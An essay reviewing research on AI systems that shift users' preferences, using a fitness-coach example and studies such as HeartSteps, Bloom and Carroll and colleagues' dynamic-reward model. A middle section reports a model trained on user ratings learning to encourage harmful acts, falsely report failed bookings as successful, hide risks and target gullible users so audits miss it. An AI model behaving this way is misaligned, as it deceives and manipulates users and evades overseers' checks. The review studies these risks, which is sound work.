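Real-time reward is appealing because the person who lives through each day is the one who judges it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to it, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. But the objective adds up scores from different cognitive states as if they were on one scale. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person normally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so in both states she would rather the agent did nothing. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing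 her for nine steps and stopping on the last totals 185. The agent therefore influences her against her preference in both states, because she scores everything higher once influenced.

Under final reward, only a person's last judgement counts. Hindsight is often wiser than earlier judgement, but this objective also lets the agent do anything to her that she will end up approving of. Standard RLHF is similar because a rater compares answers after reading them, so an answer can win by informing her or by flattering her.

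Initial reward gives the agent no reason to make Mara easier to please later, but besides causing lock-in, it can lead the agent to push someone into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of this from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that scores everything by this ambition pushes him into poetry. This changes his reward function, so that he hates being a poet and scores each step at −10. The assistant keeps him there because it still uses the reward function he started with.

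Natural shifts reward reduces lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the agent. In Mara's case, that limits the coach to one target. This reward does not help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. It also gives no credit for improvements that only the agent could bring about. If Mara would never have come to love swimming on her own, the coach must score her swimming by the standards of someone who doesn't love it.

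Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence on preferences, good or bad, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy it allows is inaction. A maths tutor could hardly teach under this constraint if learning maths changes what pupils enjoy.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right reward function. Under one proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the agent would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn such a function. Learning it would require correcting for all of a person's biases or putting her in an ideal frame of mind that nobody reaches. Even with the right function, the agent might change her into someone who no longer agreed with it, as happened to Derek.

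These objectives only roughly match real training methods. The matches assume, among other things, that a system can identify a person's cognitive state from its records, and that people in the same state change in the same ways.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon solves the problem

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward. It applies when there are finitely many states, two reward functions, and actions with deterministic outcomes, and when the person can never return to her first reward function after leaving it. If the highest long-run average reward per step that the agent could earn after changing her reward function exceeds the highest it could earn without ever changing it, then beyond some horizon every optimal policy changes it.

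In the proof, the agent reaches the point of influence in a fixed number of steps, and whatever it loses on the way is also fixed. The gain grows in proportion to the number of steps that follow, so it eventually exceeds the loss.

Mara's model falls outside the theorem because she returns to valuing varied exercise when the coach leaves her alone, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose her objection to the first target scores −100 instead of −1. Daily targets then earn −100 + 3(H − 1), which is positive from H = 35. The coach therefore has an incentive to influence her once the horizon reaches 35 days, rather than two.

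She could try to prevent this by reporting an objection that grows with the length of the plan. But once she values her count, she could exaggerate in the other direction to keep her targets. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the exaggeration on each side would never settle.

A short horizon is therefore safer in some ways. An agent that plans one day ahead cannot carry out a scheme that takes a month, and it may lose more reward by influencing people than it gains in the time available. But it also ignores delayed harm. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader distrust the site afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead publishes the headline, but would not if it looked further ahead. Such delayed harm was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer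 horizon could make another kind of influence possible, such as slowly building an addictive habit.

An agent's incentive to influence preferences can vary irregularly with its horizon. In another example from the paper's appendix, influence is impossible within one step, unprofitable for horizons of two to five steps, the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen, and unprofitable again from sixteen. Nobody could find a safe horizon for such a system by testing a few short ones and assuming the trend continues.

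It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it chose each one by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching during that session, including any later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on data from its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose. By the same reasoning, a coach that picks today's message by predicting the user's step count over the next month plans a month ahead.

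### Requiring every reward function to agree

ParetoUD, the more original of the two objectives Carroll and colleagues propose, allows an agent to influence a person's preferences if its policy as a whole is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the same reward function R_θ scores every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ. Among these policies, the agent must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest.

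The paper's example of success is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all rank staying undecided as the worst outcome. Encouraging either career therefore counts as a success, even though each choice changes what Taylor will later want.

Mara's coach, by contrast, fails the test if it sets even one target in a year. The reward function she has when she values varied exercise gives a policy a total of minus the number of targets it sets. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. They suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

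The agent also has to be more cautious the more powerful it is, because the test covers every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including those only a terrible policy would produce. If a coach became persuasive enough to make Mara despise exercise, that possible version of Mara could veto any of its advice, even though a decent coach would never make her feel that way.

The test can be permissive too, because it applies to whole policies rather than single actions. Suppose the coach can also suggest a swim, worth +1 when Mara values varied exercise and 0 when she values her count. Suggesting a swim every day for 30 days passes. So does a mixture of 15 swims and 15 targets, because the swims she likes offset the targets she objects to. This mixture totals 0 when she values varied exercise and 45 when she values her count, and it is Pareto efficient. Carroll and colleagues leave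 open how to choose among efficient policies, so their standard does not determine which of these two plans is better.

### The same model with a different story

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He scores being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his earlier state. An agent that is trained on real-time reward and plans far enough ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Most readers will think the agent has wronged him.

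They then tell another story with the same states, actions, transitions and numbers. Diana is on her sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. A nudge gets her exercising and gives her energy. When she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is too tired to welcome it. Many people would approve of the nudge, though some would call it paternalistic.

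Any objective that uses only the structure of the model gives the same policy in both stories. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to influence Bob, every such objective gives the wrong policy in one of the stories. So we can't tell from the model alone whether a change of preference is legitimate.

The smaller numbers in Mara's model avoid the suspicion that the example depends on giving both cases the same numbers. A tired person may dislike a nudge, but probably less than Bob dislikes the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, so good measurements might tell those two cases apart. Mara's numbers, however, are as believable for swimming lessons as for step targets. A nervous Mara scores a lesson at −1, comes to love the water and then scores lessons at +3, but loses her nerve again whenever she misses one. In this version, the coach that keeps booking lessons seems to be doing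 her a favour.

A better objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as whether the coach lied, whether Mara could refuse, and whether she understood what was happening to her. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such gaps, but reply that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice. A richer model could distinguish Bob from Diana, but someone would first have to decide which facts about a change make it legitimate. Nora Ammann tries to answer that question in her account of legitimate value change.

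### Earlier attempts to remove the incentive

This worry predates the model. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues wrote about hidden incentives for distributional shift, in which a system can score better by changing the people or conditions it will face later. Training a system to optimize only for the next step may hide this incentive, but they showed that other parts of the training process can reveal it.

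In the same year, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied online reward learning, in which an agent learns a reward function while already acting on it. They showed that such an agent might steer its learning towards an easily satisfied reward function, and might even choose an action that is worse than another by every reward function it is considering. They proposed making the learning process uninfluenceable, so that the agent only discovers facts about its environment. This suits a person whose preferences are settled but unknown, but it is harder to apply to Mara because what she will value next month partly depends on what the coach does.

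Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent should plan with the person's current reward function and ignore that it may change. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which reward an agent only for effects that do not pass through a delicate part of the world, such as the user's preferences. A coach could then earn reward for helping Mara sleep better, but not for making her easier to please.

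These methods remove the reward for changing someone, but they don't guarantee that she stays the same. A coach that gains nothing from her new love of step counts may still cause it by accident. Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar's own simulation of a recommender system showed how such side effects can matter, so they include accidental changes in their definition of an influence incentive.

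### Whether training finds these policies

A mathematical incentive is harmless if training never leads a system to act on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would have this effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and collected new conversations.

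Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for drug use or violence and rewarded it, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and users couldn't see the failure.

In both of these results, the system exploited wants and blind spots that users already had. A third setting comes closer to the dynamic-reward model. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It worked to change what a user did in one turn to get a better rating in the next. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. The experiment measured users' actions and ratings,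 so it does not show that what they cared about had changed.

The researchers then made all but a few of the users in the first setting independent-minded. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sound advice. An audit that sampled ordinary users would probably miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference between the trained model and the original.

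Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harm only slightly, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real users might behave differently from simulated ones, but the experiments show that an ordinary training method can produce these policies without any instruction to manipulate.

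### Replies and extensions

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) replies directly to Carroll and colleagues, objecting that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction because inaction always satisfies it. The concern about frequent inaction is fair, and Carroll and colleagues say much the same, but inaction does not always satisfy ParetoUD. It always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, yet it fails the requirement of Pareto efficiency whenever a better option also passes that test, as in Taylor's case.

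Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One constraint caps how far and how fast her preferences may move from a baseline. The baseline could be the effect of inaction or, for an educational system, the effect of a human tutor. A second constraint requires that she not regret what happened, judging by her preferences at the end. A third forbids the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate. Because their model separates beliefs from preferences, it can in theory distinguish a coach that misleads Mara about her fitness from one that changes what she enjoys.

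The requirement about regret would not protect her from daily targets, because after 30 days of them she values her count, looks back and approves, just as she does under final reward. Her protection therefore depends mostly on the cap on influence, which has a gap as written because it compares average preferences. Call her state 0 when she values varied exercise and 1 when she values her count, and let the cap be 0.2 a day. Setting a target for certain would exceed the cap, but setting one at random on one day in five would stay within it, even though each target still changes her completely for a day. If the average covers many users, a system that transformed 2% of them and left the rest alone would move it by only 0.02. Williams and colleagues found this pattern, so a cap on average influence could miss the case where protection matters most.

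Unlike the dynamic-reward model, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward function fixed while the person learns to act on it. An observer watches someone whose choices improve over time and tries to infer what she was trying to achieve. The researchers prove that particular methods succeed for some kinds of learner and that no such guarantee is possible for others. The observer never acts on the learner. A coach would have to account for Mara's learning, changes in what she values, and its own effect on both, and neither model covers all three.

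*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies lock-in across whole populations. For a single user, let V be her values, M her assistant's record of them, and E the values that best suit current social conditions. The model is

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V) and dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record, w is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If E moves at a constant speed v, she ends up trailing it by v(α + λ)/(λw).

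With the paper's default learning values (w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), a user without an assistant lags 20 steps behind social change. An assistant with the default pull of α = 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps, and one with α = 0.4 raises it to 100. Faster updating reduces the lag to 25 steps when λ is 0.4 and the pull stays at its default. The user may not notice the lag, because her trust depends on how well the assistant agrees with her, and they can agree while both are out of date.

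In this model, the best assistant has almost no influence on its user. This follows largely from the assumptions that the assistant only ever draws her towards her past and that E is always the right place for her to be. Suppose Mara's colleagues start a step-count league and her office comes to admire high totals. E then moves towards valuing the count. An assistant that remembered how much she used to enjoy swimming would slow her move towards E, which counts as a loss in the model.

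## From a passive tracker to a coach that learns

A fitness tracker infers nothing about what its wearer wants, but a coaching app may infer a great deal and act on it. The tracker studies bear on such apps through an argument with four premises:

1. Seeing a measure of an activity changes how much of it people do.
2. Part of that change does not come from a change in what they value.
3. An agent that infers preferences from behaviour will treat the whole change as evidence of what they want.
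4. An agent that acts on this inference will encourage the behaviour further, which produces more of the same evidence.

If all four are true, a coach could grow more and more confident that Mara has a preference she does not have.

The best-supported claim is that displays change behaviour, although most tracker programmes also gave people goals or advice. The evidence that behaviour can change while values stay the same is weaker. Etkin's results and those of Zahrt and colleagues fit this second claim, but neither paper measured what people valued.

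Trackers don't infer anything, so they can't provide evidence about faulty inference. An agent avoids mistaking the display's effect for Mara's preferences only if its model of her includes that effect and its data let it tell the two apart.

The agent can then reinforce its own mistake through the targets it sets. Suppose Mara would walk 7,000 steps a day without a coach. When the coach sets a target of T thousand steps, she moves a fraction r of the way towards it, so she walks n thousand steps, where n = 7 + r(T − 7). Each month the coach treats her latest average as her preference and sets the next target 1,000 steps higher. If r is below 1, her walking settles at n = 7 + r/(1 − r), which is 8,000 steps when r is 0.5 and 11,000 when r is 0.8. When r is 0.8, the coach infers that she likes to walk 11,000 steps, but she would return to 7,000 if it stopped setting targets.

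So the loop can be mild or severe, and the coach could find out which by sometimes setting no target. Similar adaptive targets already exist. In *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018) compared adaptive daily step goals with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps in a ten-week trial with 64 people.

### Where the analogy is weak

In some ways the problem is worse with a learning coach than with a tracker. A tracker shows its count whether or not the wearer responds, while a learning coach keeps the messages that work and drops the rest. Mara can also see 9,000 on her wrist and decide to ignore it, but she can't see that her coach has stopped suggesting a swim because she rarely took the suggestion. She wouldn't find out by comparing messages with a friend either, since the coach sends different messages to different people.

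Trackers overstate it in other ways, because a coach can ask the user what she wants. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that language models should learn what each user wants by asking clarifying questions, offering options and adjusting to the response. A coach that did this could learn that Mara walks home for the step count and no longer enjoys it, which no step record would show. It could also fit its advice to her, which on Nguyen's account a standardised metric cannot do.

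Asking people does not fully solve the problem, because they can be wrong about what they will enjoy, as Etkin's respondents were. Gârbacea also wants models to learn from implicit signals such as engagement, which the system itself may have produced. She lists manipulation and locking in old values among the risks of personalisation, but thinks firm limits on personalisation can manage them.

Many of Etkin's participants were students who read or coloured for about ten minutes, so the experiments don't show what would happen over a year of coaching. A similar effect could build up, or people could get used to the coach and stop noticing it. Systems that already adapt to their users are therefore better evidence than trackers.

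### How HeartSteps decides when to send a prompt

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. Researchers at several American universities have been testing it since 2015. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the reinforcement-learning algorithm that decides whether to send a suggestion at each of five times a day. The user picks these times, such as the morning commute or after dinner. The algorithm sends nothing if the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that, in the first version of the app, the team also thought it inappropriate to suggest a walk to someone who was already walking or had just finished.

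The algorithm's reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

To decide whether to send a prompt, the algorithm estimates how much the prompt would add to this reward in the user's current situation. The estimate depends on where she is, how much she has been using the app, how variable her steps have been around that time of day, and how many prompts she has had lately. It starts from the results of an earlier trial and is updated every night with her own data. The algorithm then uses a method called Thompson sampling, which sends the prompt with a probability equal to the current estimated probability that sending is worthwhile. In the original design, the probability of sending was kept between 10% and 80% so that the algorithm kept testing both options.

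It allows for fatigue with a running total that Liao and colleagues call the dosage. At each decision time, the previous dosage shrinks by 5%, and it rises by 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision. A prompt therefore still counts for about 0.77 a day later and 0.17 a week later. From the dosage x, the algorithm estimates η(x), the amount of later reward that another prompt would cost. Before the limits apply, the probability of sending is

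P(f(s)ᵀβ > η(x)),

where f(s) lists the features of the situation s, and β is the set of weights that the algorithm is still learning. This is the probability that the immediate gain from a prompt exceeds its later cost.

The algorithm accounts for fatigue only if it lowers future step counts. If Mara resented every prompt but walked anyway, her resentment would not count against the prompts.

The algorithm also plans only a few days ahead. In simulations based on the first trial, the best setting discounted reward by 10% at each decision time, so steps taken a day later counted for 59% of their value and steps a week later for 2.5%. The algorithm's model assumes that a prompt affects the future only through the dosage, so the algorithm can't plan to change what Mara values, though it might still do so by accident.

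### What the HeartSteps trials found

The first HeartSteps trial was micro-randomised, meaning that a computer repeatedly decided at random whether to send each person a suggestion. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), 37 sedentary adults completed the 42 days, and the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 at each of the five daily decision times. That gave 7,770 decision points. Researchers could compare the half hour after decision points with a suggestion to the half hour after those without one.

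This design addresses part of the inference problem. A coach that randomises its prompts can estimate how many of Mara's steps they cause, so it doesn't have to attribute all her steps to a liking for walks.

*Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a 2026 review by Yang, Li and colleagues, lists the average effect of a walking suggestion in that trial as 59 extra steps in the next half hour, less than a minute of walking. The effect was much larger at the start of the trial, when a suggestion added 271 steps and more than doubled the count, but by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect it. Suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect at any stage. In a separate study of *daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a message initially added 729 steps a day, but this effect also faded.

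The trial can't establish whether the prompts changed what people wanted or only what they did for a few weeks, because it compares prompted and unprompted half hours in the same person's life. If the prompts had given people a lasting taste for walking, they would have walked more in the unprompted half hours too, and the measured effect of a prompt could have shrunk for that reason. Boredom with the messages is a simpler explanation, but the step counts fit both.

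The randomisation also covers only the prompts. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes HeartSteps II, a year-long trial in which everyone wears a Fitbit from the first week, so any effect of wearing a tracker is present on both sides of every comparison.

Liao and colleagues reported early results for the first eight people to use the learning algorithm. On average, they took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, when they had only a Fitbit. There was no control group, so the prompts may not have caused the increase. The algorithm was slow to adjust for two users. One did not respond to prompts, and the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the probability of sending a prompt stayed between 20% and 40%. The other responded well until about 10 July and then less and less, but the algorithm did not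 begin to cut back on prompts until about 16 July. The team began revising the algorithm.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, later examined whether the algorithm had adapted to individuals. They had usable data for 63 of 91 users. For 18 of these, the algorithm's estimates favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time, and for 17 of the 18 that choice was to send a prompt. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect, to see what patterns the algorithm's random choices could produce by chance. About a fifth of the simulated trials produced a more extreme total than 18, but none had as many as 17 users for whom prompting looked better. When the researchers examined the 18 users individually, 13 had patterns that were unlikely to be due to chance.

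So the algorithm probably did learn that prompts got some people moving. It was "personalised" in that it found the situations in which a prompt raised a particular person's step count. The calculation did not include whether that person was glad of the prompt.

The same limitation affects a newer way of testing these algorithms. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built simulated HeartSteps users so that designers can compare algorithms before trying them on people, since a poor algorithm can burden users and drive them away. Each simulated user consists of hourly step counts generated from a baseline survey and a schedule of prompts. Designers could use these step counts to detect an algorithm that makes people walk less, but not one that makes them dislike walking while they walk just as much.

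Evidence about adaptive prompts in general is mixed. Yang and colleagues found 37 studies with 6,939 participants, but only four randomised trials reported enough data to combine their step counts. The pooled gain was 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Yang and colleagues consider it unclear whether adaptive apps do better than simpler ones. In one of the four trials, people with the adaptive app walked 202 fewer steps than people with a plain step counter, though that difference could be due to chance. In two others, the comparison group also had Fitbits, and the adaptive group still walked 371 and 489 more steps. Only two of the 37 studies used reinforcement learning or a similar method, and more than half lasted 12 weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about how a coach that keeps learning would affect someone over several years.

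### Coaches built on language models

Coaches based on language models can talk with users about goals and circumstances that wristbands don't record. How they learn to use this information depends on how their developers measure success, and published studies often use a rating.

Google's 2025 paper *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* reports more than 7,000 ratings and other annotations from ordinary users and experts. In one part, 20 raters judged three systems on each of 50 invented users. Ratings like these can show that advice is clear and sensible, but not what happens to someone who follows it for a year.

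A later Google system plans towards a number. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, define a health age that rises or falls with resting heart rate, steps, sleep and vigorous activity. For each of these, they take the relative risk of disease HR from published studies and give it a weight w. The difference between a person's health age and her actual age is

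10 × Σ w ln(HR).

With a weight of 1, a habit linked to 20% more risk adds about 1.8 years.

A second model, trained on wearable data from about 97,000 people, predicts how a user's measurements would change over 12 weeks if she walked more, slept longer or exercised more. The system searches for changes in behavior that would lower her health age without too much effort, and a language model turns the best options into a plan.

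The designers choose this objective, so it is what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward. The system does not score higher when Mara becomes easier to please. Its score also does not drop if the plan takes up the evenings she would have spent with friends, unless that is counted as effort.

The system estimates effort from what the user has done before. For one person it classed as less able to stick to a plan, it chose changes predicted to improve health age by 1.3 years, although the largest predicted improvement was 6.7 years. This caution is sensible, but it relies on past behaviour to measure capacity. Professional coaches who reviewed the plans pointed out that wearables don't record work schedules and caring duties. A mother who slept six hours a night because of a new baby could look like someone who finds it hard to sleep longer.

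Five lifestyle coaches compared plans for 49 real user profiles without knowing which plans used the predictions. They preferred the plans based on predictions in 71.4% of comparisons, and expected people to stick to them better in 71.0%. Five clinicians judged nearly all the plans safe. Nobody followed the plans, so the adherence figure is the coaches' forecast. The reviewers also found that the system sometimes told very active people who slept too little to walk more. Lee and colleagues had set no upper limit on step targets.

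The predictions may also be wrong because the model learned from people living their ordinary lives, and people who walk more differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effects it forecasts are not guaranteed. If Mara walked an extra hour a day because she expected to be two years "younger" by spring, and the forecast was wrong, a false belief would have changed her behaviour, much as one from a faulty tracker might.

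Other coaches are designed to change motivation directly. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the instructions for a coach that uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which clients voice their own reasons for change. The coach listens for "change talk", such as "I want" or "I will", asks questions to deepen it, and repeats it back in summaries.

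This makes it harder for a coach to correct itself by asking questions. "I want to walk more" is normally good evidence of what someone wants, but here the questions are meant to draw out such statements. Mara might say it because she has felt that way for years, or because the last five questions all invited reasons to walk. To find out which, the coach would also have to ask what she would rather do.

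### A field study with real users

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about users, because the study followed them for four weeks and had a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 54 adults with Apple Watches to an exercise app with a language-model coach called Beebo, or to a version without language-model features. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as the user completed the plan.

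Across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before. The coach did not seem to add to this increase. The estimated gain was 692 steps smaller with the coach, with a standard error of 432, so the difference could easily be chance. Activity seemed to hold up slightly better from week to week in the group with the coach, but this difference was no more certain.

The groups differed more in their beliefs. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the coach and 0.8 without it. In daily surveys, people's view of themselves as physically active also rose more with the coach (0.8 against 0.3). Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on the surveys because they had asked many questions without firm predictions, so these differences are only suggestive.

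They also report that people with the coach enjoyed exercise more, but this claim is weaker because it relies on interviews, in which one participant said "I look forward to working out now". Scores on the questionnaire about whether exercise is enjoyable rose by 0.3 with the coach and 0.2 without it, which is hardly a difference.

The coach's most likely effect was therefore on beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as exercise. One user thought she was inactive until the app helped her see that digging in the garden was exercise too. An agent rewarded for steps would have received no reward for the conversation that taught her this.

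### Changed opinions and changed values

Experiments outside health coaching show more clearly that conversational systems can change people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises three of them. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on a policy issue. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. Costello and colleagues (2024) had people talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

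The effect in the last experiment persisted, whereas the effect of the HeartSteps prompts disappeared within a month. But all three outcomes are opinions or beliefs, which can change while values stay the same. Views on policy are harder to classify, because a person may change her mind about a law after learning more about its consequences or after coming to care about different ones. An agent that recorded both kinds of change as new values would often be wrong.

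Besides persuading a user, a system can influence her by agreeing with whatever she already says, which researchers call sycophancy. Two participants in the Bloom study complained of something like this. One said that the coach "just took whatever I said" and never pushed for more, and another felt that it kept offering to reduce the plan. But many others liked this gentleness, and the coach's instructions encouraged it, so the complaints do not show that the system had learned to flatter. Williams and colleagues did observe a model learning to flatter when they trained it on approval, but they used simulated users, whose values nobody could measure.

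Conversations change real people's beliefs, and training a system on approval can lead it to flatter simulated people in harmful ways, but the argument from trackers to learning agents lacks evidence connecting these two findings. To provide it, researchers would have to follow real users of a system that learns from their approval, and track what they care about as well as what they say and do.

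It is similarly hard to tell whether users have become dependent on a coach. People who used Bloom with its coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people who used it without the coach, and Jörke and colleagues warn that a friendly character may encourage attachment and overreliance. But long use is weak evidence of either, because talking to a coach takes longer than ticking boxes. If Mara opened such an app every morning, she might have come to want its company, or she might only be rescheduling walks because of rain.

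## Which changes of preference are legitimate

Even if someone proved that a coach had changed what Mara wants, that wouldn't show that the coach had wronged her. Friends, teachers and novels also change what people want, often for the better. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards for when such a change is legitimate, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same people. In each of the five cases below, the change is real and a tracker or coach helped cause it.

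- **Ana** bought a tracker out of curiosity. She took longer routes to see what 10,000 steps felt like, and found that she loves walking. She would now walk without the tracker.
- **John and Shelley**, the couple in Nguyen's story, skip the opera and cancel dinners to reach their step goals. Suppose they now care about the count for its own sake.
- **Beth** values her health but used to prefer the sofa every evening. She bought a tracker because she knew its reminders would make it unpleasant to skip a walk. Six months later, she prefers the walk.
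- **Carol** belonged to a hill-walking club. Her tracker missed 40% of her steps, so she decided that hills were beyond her, and she has since lost her taste for them.
- **Dan** wanted to run a half marathon. His coach earns reward when he meets his goals, so it learned to suggest easier ones. A year later he is content with a short run and no longer wants to race.

### Self-determination and the ability to change course

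In the series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gained and uses its power, whatever one thinks of its decisions. She likewise judges a change of value by how it came about. When people's values change, so does the standard they would use to judge the result, and it is unclear whether the old or the new standard should count.

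Ammann's main examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. All three end up loving jazz, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how their preferences changed.

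Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on how much the person determined the process herself, and on whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first visits freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology. Finley's case is in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but they had no prior wish to explore jazz, and the recommender served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann presents this account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

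Ana does well on this test. Like Finley, she had no idea what she would come to love, but she chose the longer routes and could have gone back to the shorter ones. Carol does badly. She could have returned to the hills any weekend, but she saw no reason to because she didn't know about the fault. John and Shelley's case is less clear. They can take their trackers off, but if they judge their holiday by the step count, they will see a high total and conclude that nothing is wrong. The ability to change course has to include some chance of noticing a reason to do so.

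Beth's case is difficult for a different reason. She decided more of the process herself than any of the others did, but she did so by making it harder for herself to change course, because a tracker she could comfortably ignore would not have worked.

### Objections from readers

One of Ammann's readers compared some changes of preference to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might approve of such a change both beforehand and with full knowledge, even though they couldn't interrupt it. Ammann saw the appeal of this example, but she is wary of relying on what an idealised version of a person would accept, because there might be several such versions and nobody knows what they would accept. She also admits that her standard would normally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

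Another reader pointed out that people take on the values of almost any group they join, and that others usually accept this, but doubted that voluntary choice is enough to make a change legitimate. For example, a pill might make whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer and come with a million dollars. Each pill would make the next one easier to accept, so a decent person could willingly keep taking them until they were like a mass murderer.

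Dan's year with his coach could go the same way. Suppose he runs 30 kilometres a week and the coach proposes cutting his distance by 5% every week. He may not mind any single cut, but after 26 weeks he is running about 8 kilometres a week, a reduction he would have refused at the start.

A third reader held that people's most basic values are the ones they don't want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change affects only the means to those values. One can describe nearly any change this way. Dan could say that racing and short runs are both means to contentment and still object to how his coach led him from one to the other.

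### When preventing a change does harm

Ammann also claims that preventing a legitimate change can wrong someone. One of her arguments, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. Another is that freedom includes shaping one's own life without arbitrary interference. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi similarly argued in 2023 that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through a life-changing choice.

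Ammann gives the example of George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only the values he already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to find something new to care about. A coach that had classed Ana as someone who dislikes exercise, and so never suggested a walk, might have harmed her in the same way without changing her at all.

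Not every missed opportunity wrongs someone. A record shop that stocks no jazz doesn't wrong Daniel, because he can go to another shop. The complaint is more serious when a single system selects most of what a person sees, because she may never learn what it left out.

### Consent when people mispredict the effect

In medicine, the usual standard is informed consent. By that standard, a change of preference is legitimate if a competent person who knew the important facts agreed in advance to the process that caused it. Beth's change easily meets this standard. Carol agreed to wear an accurate tracker but got a faulty one. Dan agreed to coaching, but nobody told him that the coach's reward depended on how many goals he met.

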